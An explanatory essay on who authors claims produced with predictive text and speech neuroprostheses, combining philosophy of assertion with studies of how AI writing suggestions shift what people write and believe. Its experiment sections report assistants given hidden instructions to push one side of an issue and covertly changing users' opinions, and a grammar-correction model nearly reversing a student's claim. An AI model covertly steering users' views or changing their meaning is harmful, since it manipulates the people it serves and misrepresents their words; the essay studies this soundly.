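# Who authors a claim made through predictive text or a speech neuroprosthesis

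## What it means to author a claim

Predictive text, a feature of email programs and phones, suggests the next word or sentence as a person types. A speech neuroprosthesis, made for people who cannot talk because of paralysis, uses an implant and a computer to turn the brain activity of attempted or imagined speech into text or a synthetic voice. Both technologies use language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to sequences of words. A program can therefore choose part of a sentence that reaches other people under someone's name, which makes it unclear whose claim the sentence makes.

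Suppose a woman is emailing her town council about a plan to close the high street to cars. She suspects a few shops might lose some trade. She types "The closure", and her email program suggests "will drive small shops out of business". That is a stronger claim than she had in mind, but it reads well, so she accepts it and sends the email.

The other case is real. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the research, names him as Casey Harrell in *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. When Harrell tries to speak, his implant records activity in the part of the brain that drives the muscles of speech, and a screen shows the most likely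 words. One sentence it showed was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Harrell graded his sentences for accuracy and marked this one "mostly correct", a step below "one word wrong". So he meant most of it, but some of it, perhaps the killer whales, came from the machine.

Asking who authored either sentence combines four questions. Who chose the words? Who asserted the claim, putting it forward as true and becoming answerable for its truth? Who owns the content, in the sense of endorsing it on reflection? And who is responsible for the utterance, which depends on how much control a person had over it and what they could foresee?

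The answers differ for the letter. The program worded most of the sentence, but the woman asserted it, since she sent it to the council as a statement of fact. It is unclear whether she owns it, because if a friend asked her about it the next day, she might stand by it or admit that it went too far. She is responsible for it on any ordinary view, because she read it, could have deleted it and knew it was going to the council.

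Harrell's sentence is a harder case. The wording came partly from him and partly from the device, and if he never wanted to say anything about killer whales, he probably didn't assert anything about them. Blaming him for mentioning them would be odd, though if he knows the device makes mistakes, he may bear some responsibility for how he uses it. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue for this kind of reason that ownership and responsibility need to be judged separately.

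### Animator, author and principal

In the essay "Footing", in *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the idea of "the speaker" into three roles. The animator, or "talking machine", produces the sound. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to their content. In everyday talk one person fills all three roles, so the single word "speaker" usually causes no confusion.

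Goffman's animator, author and principal can be different people. In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of having tapped his phones, and Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis answered that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Lewis was the animator and Obama the principal. A third person may well have drafted the statement, but reporters did not need to know who wrote it to know that the denial was Obama's. With a ghostwritten speech, the politician both delivers the words and stands behind them, and the speechwriter is the author. Goffman's own example adds an interpreter, who animates a speech in another language while the original speaker, who may not have written any of it, remains committed to what it says.

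Goffman's scheme fits the machine cases fairly well, but two of its roles each combine things that can occur separately. His author chooses both sentiments and words, whereas software that corrects "buisness" to "business" chooses neither. The program that finished the woman's sentence supplied a phrase and, with it, a stronger opinion. Goffman's author is also a "someone", which is a reason to prefer the neutral term "wording" where a program may have chosen the words. His principal is both the person whose beliefs the words express and the person committed to them. An accepted suggestion can commit a writer to something she does not quite believe, so assertion and ownership need separate questions. The scheme does not cover blame, because its three roles concern how an utterance comes about.

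People who voice someone else's words normally have ways of showing it. *Footing* (Gill, 2023) describes a recorded medical consultation in which a patient wanted to raise the possibility that a blood transfusion in the 1980s had given her HIV. She told the doctor, with a laugh, that her children kept asking whether she had ever had an AIDS test. She spoke the words but attributed the worry to her children, and could then report, as if answering them, that she had never had one. Nothing in the letter shows the council where the woman stopped composing and the program began.

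### Assertion as a commitment

The woman composed only two words of the sentence, yet it counts as her assertion. A common explanation in philosophy is that asserting something means taking on a commitment that other people may hold you to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* separates two versions of this idea. In the first, which goes back to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, a speaker accepts that others may blame her if the claim is false and she has no good excuse. William Alston described it in much the same way. The second version concerns what the speaker must do after making the claim. Robert Brandom holds that she must defend it against legitimate challenges, and that her hearers may claim whatever follows from it. According to John MacFarlane, a speaker who is challenged can give adequate grounds, refer the challenger to another asserter whose testimony she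 relied on, or withdraw the claim.

None of these accounts mentions who composed the words. If a councillor writes back to ask the woman how she knows that the shops will close, she has to give him grounds or retract the claim, and answering "my email program suggested it" does neither. MacFarlane's middle option, passing the question on, requires another asserter, and the program hardly vouched for the sentence's truth by offering a likely ending for it.

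The wording still affects what she has committed herself to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps" weaken a speaker's commitment, and words such as "surely" strengthen it. The woman suspected that a few shops *might* lose trade, but she told the council that the closure *will* ruin them. A suggestion can give a writer much more to defend even when it doesn't change the topic or the general drift.

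Assertion may involve more than commitment. Peter Pagin's counterexample, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a speaker who declares that she hereby commits herself to the truth of the proposition that black swans exist. She takes on the commitment, yet seems only to have announced it, without asserting that black swans exist. Some defenders of the commitment view reply that she does assert it, though not in those words. Marsili and Green think the test is unreliable, but they too grant that assertion does not reduce entirely to its social effects. The dispute changes little for the letter to the council, since the woman both presented the claim as true and became answerable for it. It matters more for Harrell, because listeners may hold him to a sentence that he has not asserted.

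A person can even assert something without producing an utterance, by having a spokesperson say it. Ludwig explains in *Proxy Assertion* that the principal has to authorise her to speak for him, and the audience has to understand the general practice and know that she holds the role. Her words then commit the principal as if he had spoken them himself, even if he is asleep at the time. In one of Ludwig's examples, Richard Nixon's spokesman stated on the president's behalf that no one had put the decision about a Mr Fitzgerald before Nixon. If Nixon knew that to be false, the lie was Nixon's. The spokesman needed only to believe that he was saying what Nixon wanted him to say.

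Ludwig compares a spokesperson who improvises to a ghostwriter. She knows the principal's views but finds her own words for them, so the principal cannot have intended each detail. Reporters tend to adjust for this by writing that the spokesperson said it. An accepted predictive-text suggestion resembles straightforward ghostwriting, since the writer sees the text before she puts it forward. An implant that talks while its user is still forming the sentence is closer to the improvising spokesperson, but the listener cannot make the reporter's adjustment because the words seem to come from the user himself. In Harrell's case, the researchers trained the synthetic voice to sound as he did before ALS.

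### The technologies in brief

Predictive text covers a wide range of software. At one end, a phone corrects the spelling of a single word, often automatically. In the middle, it displays a few candidate words above the keyboard, and the user taps one or ignores them all. At the far end, a program drafts the rest of a sentence or a complete reply to a message. Tools further along this range can supply more of the content as well as the wording.

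The longer suggestions and speech implants both rely on a language model, which engineers train on large amounts of text to estimate how probable any sequence of words is. After "can you turn on the air", for example, "conditioning" is far more probable than "conditional". A writing tool can offer the most probable continuation. In an implant, the model's estimate serves as a prior, meaning the probability of a word sequence before the computer takes the user's brain signal into account. A clear signal can outweigh the prior, but when the signal is faint or ambiguous, the prior has more influence and the output drifts towards what people usually say. This often helps, but the prior is a poor guide when someone means something unusual.

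A speech neuroprosthesis records activity through electrodes on or in the brain. Harrell has four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the area that controls the movements of speech. A decoder estimates sounds or words from the recorded activity and works with a language model to produce the text. Harrell has to try to speak, though he need not make a sound, and the system does not read his thoughts in general. Over nearly two years he produced 183,060 sentences in daily life, and Card and colleagues report that 53.3% were right as first displayed. He corrected another 12.9%, and 26.1% stayed at "mostly correct". He marked strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, so many of the errors were probably trivial. Even so, the "mostly correct" group contains nearly 48,000 sentences that he partly meant.

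### Whether there is a draft

For authorship, the most important difference between the two technologies is whether the user sees the words before anyone else does. As Maslen and Rainey point out, the texter watches the words appear, can reject a prediction or undo a correction, and communicates nothing until she presses send. Sending is a second decision, separate from the decision to write. She may miss errors, but she has had the chance to catch them. Continuous synthetic speech, as Maslen and Rainey envisaged it, has no drafting stage, and others can hear each word as soon as the device produces it. The user may also find it hard to say afterwards whether the device altered anything, because people often start a sentence before they have settled on its words.

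Harrell's system lies between the two. Words appear on the screen as he tries to say them, he can correct them after each utterance, and he can have the synthetic voice speak the sentence at the end. When he pastes the text into an email, he has a draft that he can revise before anyone else reads it. When he talks with someone who can see the screen, that person can read a wrong word before he fixes it.

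Checking takes time, and the conversation may move on in the meantime. Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, describe a recurring trade-off in designing these devices between speed and clarity about whose speech it is. A faster device lets its user say more of what he wants to say, but the AI that makes it faster also adds a layer of interpretation between the brain signal and the sentence.

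Some devices give the user no draft to review before they speak. A 2026 review, *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*, describes a "brain-to-voice" implant for people with ALS that synthesises speech with a delay of less than 10 milliseconds. The user hears the voice as he attempts the words and can adjust it as he goes, but he cannot take back a sound once it has played. Losing the draft need not give the machine more control over the wording. At that speed, a decoder must produce each sound before it has the rest of the sentence, so a language model has much less opportunity to replace the user's words with likelier ones.

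## How text suggestions are made and how they change what people write

When the woman writing to her council typed "The closure", her email program had two words from which to guess the rest of her sentence. Gmail's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as people type, is a useful example because the Google engineers who built it published how it makes such guesses. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that Gmail was running at the time. Newer tools use much larger models but go through much the same steps.

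### From keystroke to suggestion

The program first gathers context. Smart Compose uses the words typed so far, the subject line, the date and time, the user's locale and, in a reply, the previous email. The date makes the model more likely to suggest "Happy Thanksgiving" in November, and the locale helps it predict whether the user will write "behavior" or "behaviour".

A tool that runs on a general-purpose language model also needs an instruction, which the user normally doesn't see. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) print the instruction they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o in an experiment. They told the model what topic the user was writing about and asked it to act as an autocomplete assistant, keeping each suggestion to ten words or fewer. A developer could also put an opinion in the instruction, and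 the user would see only the resulting suggestions.

From the context, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Smart Compose's vocabulary has 50,000 English words. To build a phrase, the program keeps a short list of promising candidates, extends each one with its likeliest next words, throws away all but the best, and repeats this until the phrases end. Engineers call the method beam search. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its words, each worked out in the light of the words before it:

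P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | context, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Smart Compose scores a phrase by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Each probability is below one, which would make longer phrases score lower, so Smart Compose adjusts the score for length.

Suppose that after "The closure" the model gives "will" a probability of 0.5 and "might" 0.1, and that "hurt small shops" is equally likely to follow either. "Will hurt small shops" is then five times as probable as "might hurt small shops". Smart Compose displays only the highest-scoring phrase, and only if its score passes a threshold engineers set to control how often suggestions appear. The woman meant to write "might", but the only suggestion she could see is "will hurt small shops". The score estimates what people usually write next, not whether the claim is true or whether she believes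 it.

Finally, the user can accept the suggestion with a keystroke, ignore it and keep typing, or accept it and then edit it. She may not yet have decided how to finish the sentence, because Smart Compose runs its model after almost every keystroke, and Google required it to respond within 60 milliseconds in 90% of cases.

### How much of the claim each tool supplies

Longer suggestions are more likely to differ from what the writer would have written alone. Chen and colleagues had several models predict the next words of finished emails and examined the predictions with high enough confidence to display. One-word predictions were right about 85% of the time, while five-word predictions matched all five words 32% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the mismatches were probably harmless, since "see you Monday" and "see you on Monday" count as different, but a longer phrase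 can also more easily include a claim that the writer did not have in mind.

| Tool | What the writer provides | What the program can add |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrection | Every word, with typing errors | Spelling, and occasionally a wrong word, such as "now" for "not" |
| Next-word prediction | The sentence so far | One word, which may settle how strong the claim is ("will" or "might") |
| Phrase completion | The start of a sentence | Most of what the sentence says about its subject |
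| Whole-reply suggestion | Nothing beyond the message she is answering | The entire answer, including whether it is yes or no |
| Drafting and rewriting | An instruction, some notes or a finished text | New wording throughout, new arguments, sometimes a new conclusion |

One product can offer several kinds of suggestion. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024) describes Google's phone keyboard, which corrects mistyped, missing, extra or swapped letters, completes words, predicts the next word and offers longer phrases inline. Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to incoming email, picks from a fairly small list that people have vetted. Vetting keeps out strange claims, but even a stock answer like "Yes, I agree" is a complete assertion.

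Rewriting looks safer than drafting because the writer has already made her claim and only wants it tidied up. *Proofread* (2024) describes a Gboard feature that corrects a whole passage with one tap, and presents it as suited to fast typists who would rather not check their words as they go. These users depend on the model to preserve their meaning.

A model asked only to correct grammar can also change what a text means. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. They gave each essay, with an expert's feedback, to three commercial models and asked for several kinds of revision, one of them limited to grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. When asked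 to correct the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku changed the first phrase to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means nearly the opposite. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the essays using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The models' revisions shifted the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in one direction. Embeddings also reflect style, so a large shift doesn't prove that a claim has changed. The near-reversal of the student's reason is more direct evidence of a changed claim.

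### The 2023 experiment with a biased assistant

Most later work on suggestions and opinions builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 adults in the United States to write at least five sentences in answer to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. Another 508 had an assistant that suggested text presenting social media as good for society, and 491 had one that suggested text presenting it as bad.

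The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. When a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, the software sent the text to the model, and grey words appeared letter by letter after the cursor. The participant could accept them one at a time with the tab key. The software also inserted a hidden prefix before the participant's text. The prefix was a question about whether social media is good for society, followed by "Explain why social media is good for society", or "bad" for the other group. In early trials, the model still followed writers who argued firmly for the other side. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction, an infix, just before the participant's latest sentence. It read "One sentence continuing the essay explaining why social media is good", or "bad". With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

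A separate group of 500 people marked whether each sentence in the finished posts argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that it is bad and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

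Haste explains part of this. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, some of whom may have accepted suggestions just to save time. It was about half as large but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

After the writing task, everyone answered a survey on whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. The shifts were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call small. The shift in the writing was 0.5. The two scales differ, but the gap suggests that some participants wrote claims they did not come to believe.

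Few participants noticed that the assistant was biased. Among those who agreed with it, only 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. To check whether participants had guessed the experiment's purpose and played along, Jakesch and colleagues asked them what it was for. Only about 14% mentioned an effect on opinions.

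The researchers deliberately made the manipulation strong to learn what such a tool could do, including if someone set out to abuse it. An ordinary email program has no hidden instruction to argue one side. GPT-3 is also old now, but that is no reason to expect a smaller effect today, because a newer model would write more convincingly and follow its instructions better.

The researchers did not survey participants' opinions before the task, because stating a view might have made people stick to it. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds, or for how long. Cornell researchers studied the effect on attitudes again in experiments published in 2026.

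### How an idea gets into the text

In the assisted posts, 11.5% of the sentences came entirely from the model. Participants wrote 63% without accepting any suggestion and composed the rest jointly with the model. The model's 11.5% is a modest share for such a large change in what the posts argued, so the suggestions may also have influenced participants in ways other than through the wording they accepted.

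In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write on the same question with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. The interviews suggested a cycle with three stages. First, the suggestion caught the writer's attention. Several people said they had paused to think of a sentence and ended up reading the suggested one instead. Next, they decided whether to include it, usually by asking whether they agreed with it, but sometimes only whether it contradicted their views. Finally, they made it their own by shortening it, rephrasing it or adding an example from their lives, though they generally kept the underlying idea.

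One participant had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media. The assistant kept suggesting fake news, mental health and harassment, and the participant accepted these points because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. Even people who rejected a suggestion could still write about its topic to argue against it.

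This matters for ownership. A writer who agrees with each point she accepts may well endorse every sentence of the finished post. But if the assistant had offered different points, she might have agreed with those too and reached a different conclusion.

Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because this analysis reuses old data, it isn't independent confirmation. They sorted the text and the suggestions into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people wrote with it. When a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were about four times as high. In the words participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

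Some of the association in the last figure must come from the writers' own choice of topic, because the assistant continued whatever they had already typed. Someone who had started writing about loneliness would naturally get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two assistants is stronger evidence that suggestions changed what people wrote, because writers were assigned to an assistant at random. Each group's posts leaned towards the topics that its assistant favoured.

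The logs also contain a sign of the first stage. On average, participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds, while the control group's pauses long enough to trigger a suggestion added up to 72 seconds. Participants probably spent the extra time reading and judging the suggestions.

### What readers take the writer to believe

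A council officer who reads the woman's email will form an impression of her as well as of the closure. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies that measured such impressions. In the main one, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph giving their views. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the person's own paragraph. Participants could edit the result until it reflected their opinion.

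Then 10,017 other people rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI was involved. The main analysis left out cases where writers preferred their own version, so it covers AI text that people were content to use. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Readers rated the paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and found the writers more optimistic and less angry. They were also more likely to think the writers were well educated, well paid and native speakers of English.

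The changes were largest when the model had only a rating or bullet points to work from, and roughly half as large when it had the writer's full paragraph. This fits the idea that a tool influences a claim more when the writer supplies less of it.

Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them by comparing the impression given by the AI-assisted paragraph with that given by the writer's own. A writer's own paragraph is an imperfect guide to what he thinks, particularly if he writes badly. In 63% of cases writers preferred the AI version, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Some of the added confidence may therefore have been confidence that writers had but could not express. The added extremity is harder to defend this way, because most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

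A smaller experiment seems to point in the opposite direction. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Among those who relied on it heavily, the proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. These users chose how much to rely on it, and perhaps people with no firm view were more willing to let it write. The tasks also differed. Röttger's models always received some statement of the writer's position, whereas a chatbot asked only for an essay has no position to express and may well write a balanced one. Either way, the text can differ from what the person would have said.

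The impressions affected how much money readers entrusted to writers. In one follow-up study, 802 readers each received 20 pence and decided how much to give to a paragraph's writer. The amount they gave would triple, and the writer could choose how much to return. Readers gave 1.56 pence more to writers whose paragraphs came from AI.

Another study measured persuasion by having 7,996 readers rate their agreement with five political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human ones did, on a scale of 0 to 100. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, but there was no advantage where it had changed them only a little.

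The main study also found that AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. A paragraph with a large distortion therefore tended to be compared with a weak one, which would make it look more persuasive even if the distortion itself had no effect.

### Uniform style across cultures

Readers in the main study also rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike than the human ones on 22 of the 29 qualities. If many people use the same few models, their writing may become more similar, though the effect may not be the same for everyone.

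Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some participants had autocomplete from GPT-4o, and the rest wrote unaided. The Indian and American texts were more similar when written with AI. A program trained to tell them apart correctly classified 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the leave emails alone, which lacked cues as obvious as the name of a dish, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. AI moved the Indian texts towards unaided American writing more than it moved the American texts towards unaided Indian writing, though both shifts were small.

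Suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar does not explain the convergence. The suggestions leaned towards American life. The first festival offered was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. An Indian participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family, while one who used them wrote about lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations".

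Whole drafts can change style more thoroughly, making it either more or less direct. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own languages. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could request an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more apologies, polite requests and similar markers than the American ones. The direct draft removed 3.70 markers per 100 words from the Japanese emails, and the apologetic draft added 4.90 to the American ones. Drafts that matched the writer's own culture changed the count by only about 0.2 and 0.5.

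The pattern could arise even if people were not especially open to a foreign style. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If people keep nearly all of a draft, their emails will end up close to it, and the change will be largest for those whose own style was furthest from it. The researchers picked the drafts for maximum contrast, so everyday differences are probably smaller.

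A change in style can also change what a person claims. One of the apologetic drafts, a request for leave at short notice, included the sentence "I apologize for this selfish request". An American employee who sent that would be telling her boss that her request is selfish.

Evidence from outside experiments is broader but less direct. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave an OpenAI model the first halves of real news sentences and compared its endings with the human ones. In 100,000 English examples, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Words with that meaning were among those the model overused most in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek then tracked each language's 20 most overused words in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. Their use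 rose by 15.1% on average, while use of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5%. The timing fits the spread of ChatGPT, but word counts can't distinguish journalists who used AI from those who picked up the words by reading.

Rewriting by a language model can also weaken traces of a writer's first language. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found a large effect when a model rewrote whole research abstracts, but describes the result as an upper bound because few researchers use a model that way.

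Whether shared tools must make everyone sound the same depends on how far people conform. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work this out in a mathematical model. Each writer has a preferred style r, the shared language model has a style q, and a number λ between 0 and 1 measures the pressure to conform. Over time the writer's style settles at

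(1 − λ)r + λq

Suppose one person would like to apologise in 60% of her requests and another in 10%, while the language model does so in 20%. If λ is 0.8, they end up apologising in 28% and 18%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10. Writers' styles become identical only if λ reaches 1 or they wanted the same style to begin with. Retraining the language model on its users' writing changes the style they converge on, but it doesn't change the differences between them if everyone conforms equally. Personalised models can preserve more variety. These results come from theory and simulation, and nobody has measured λ for real writers.

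### Whether writers can simply refuse

One objection is that nobody has to accept a suggestion. If the woman did not want to say that the closure would ruin small shops, she could have kept typing, so the sentence is as much hers as any other.

Writers often refuse suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues recorded 12,015 suggestions, and writers accepted only 12.3% of them. In the 2023 experiment, about one participant in four accepted nothing, and those who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. When Sakai and colleagues offered drafts, only 64% of the American participants requested one for both emails, compared with 96.6% of the Japanese participants. Some of the Americans who declined wanted to write what they really felt. Sakai and colleagues measured style only in people who had used both drafts, so their style figures exclude those who declined.

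People can also limit a chatbot's influence on their writing by declining to have it write for them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 people a chatbot, and 28 of them generated little or none of their text with it, using it only for information or criticism, if at all. Their essays resembled those of people who had written alone.

A low acceptance rate can be misleading. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, participants accepted only 12.3% of suggestions, but these supplied 53% of the text in the average Indian essay and 42% in the average American one. The tool made a new suggestion whenever a writer paused for a tenth of a second, so it made a great many. Writers dismissed over two-thirds of the rejected suggestions within half a second by continuing to type, probably without reading them properly. Those rejections are weak evidence of how writers respond to suggestions they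 have stopped to read.

Editing is a weaker safeguard when the text already looks finished. With short autocomplete phrases, people changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in about 60% of tasks. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' main study were given a complete paragraph and explicitly asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it in only 23% of cases, and most changes were minor. They had already written their own paragraph, so accepting the AI's version saved them no work. People with more at stake than a survey payment might be more careful.

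Telling writers about the problem did not help either. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a notice before editing and again before choosing a version. For part of the group, the notice warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more often than other writers and were just as likely to prefer the AI paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues then tried changing the AI paragraphs to match writers' positions more closely. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no reliable difference. Generating several paragraphs and automatically choosing the one closest to the writer's predicted position cut the added extremity by more than half. But the chosen paragraphs seemed less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

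Rejecting a suggestion also doesn't undo the effect of having read it. A writer who rejects a point about cyberbullying has still started thinking about cyberbullying. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, one participant said the assistant had no influence on them, since they had rejected some of its suggestions. But the same participant had accepted two of its general statements about social media and then written about personal experience to explain them.

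## Whether writers come to believe the suggested view

A writer can accept a suggested sentence to save time without changing her opinion. An attitude shift is a change in the opinion she reports when asked. Jakesch and colleagues found such a shift in 2023, but they had no record of what their participants thought before they started writing. Some of the same researchers studied the question again in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

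### Essays on testing, fracking and the death penalty

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two online experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote without help. Others saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group wrote without autocomplete but first read a fixed list of the model's arguments for testing, so that the researchers could see whether the arguments alone changed people's minds. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

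The suggestions ran to about 24 words, long enough for a claim and a supporting reason. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* gives an example from an essay on the death penalty. The participant had typed "In my view" but had not yet expressed a view when the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

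On the survey's scale, 1 meant disagreement, 3 meant unsure and 5 meant full agreement. People who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. That average could mean that everyone moved a little, or that half of them moved a full point, say from unsure to leaning in favour. People who had only read the list moved less, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

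For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, long enough for most people to forget their exact answers and feel little pressure to repeat them. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on the death penalty and modified organisms and conservative on the other two. Opinions shifted from the earlier answers towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. Because the assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others, a general drift in one political direction can't explain the result.

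Science News Explores reports that three-quarters of the participants who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Dolan adds that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and explained it to others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, since similar warnings have helped people to resist misinformation. Press accounts describe the warning differently. Science News Explores likens it to OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes a warning about misinformation. Mor Naaman, the paper's senior author, said the team told people that the AI would be biased, or had been. The wording may matter,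 because some warnings about chatbots do work.

Knowing about an influence doesn't always cancel it. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game with a computer. The experimenters repeatedly told some players that the computer's praise had nothing to do with how well they were playing. These players still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than players who got neutral feedback did.

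Williams-Ceci's experiments measured opinions only in the short term. The shift may have faded by the following week, or it may build up with repeated use.

### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the participants in the first experiment accepted no suggested words, but Dolan and Science News Explores both report that these participants' opinions also shifted.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", and that exposure "may be enough". The first remark could mean only that the average shift remains when the analysis includes these participants, which is a weaker claim than saying they shifted as a group. Neither article gives the size of their shift.

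They also chose to accept nothing, so comparing them with the control group no longer compares randomly assigned groups. But this probably made a shift harder to detect. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it, so the refusers here may have started out further from its position than the average participant.

Expertise may not protect writers from being influenced by suggestions. Requarth, who writes about scientists' use of AI, argues that spotting a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that a suggestion has changed which problems seem worth thinking about.

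### Three explanations

As Williams-Ceci told Dolan, the experiments could not identify what causes the shift. Williams-Ceci named cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as possible explanations. Their predictions differ, and the case of the woman who sent her council a stronger claim than she believed can illustrate how.

According to the dissonance explanation, the writer is bothered by a mismatch between what she wrote and what she believes. She has already sent the email, so her belief is easier to change than the text. If this is right, the shift in belief should be largest in people whose text contradicts their earlier opinion, and close to zero in people who already agreed with the assistant. It should also be smaller when the writer can explain the mismatch another way, such as "the program put that in".

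Self-perception theory can explain a change of view without assuming that the writer feels discomfort. Suppose a woman uses predictive text to email the council about a closure, and a friend later asks what she thinks about it. If she has no settled answer, she remembers what she told the council and concludes that this must be her view, treating her email as evidence of its writer's beliefs, much as a stranger would. The theory predicts the largest shifts in people whose opinions were vague. It also predicts a smaller shift if she knows that the program chose the words, because they are then weaker evidence of what she believes.

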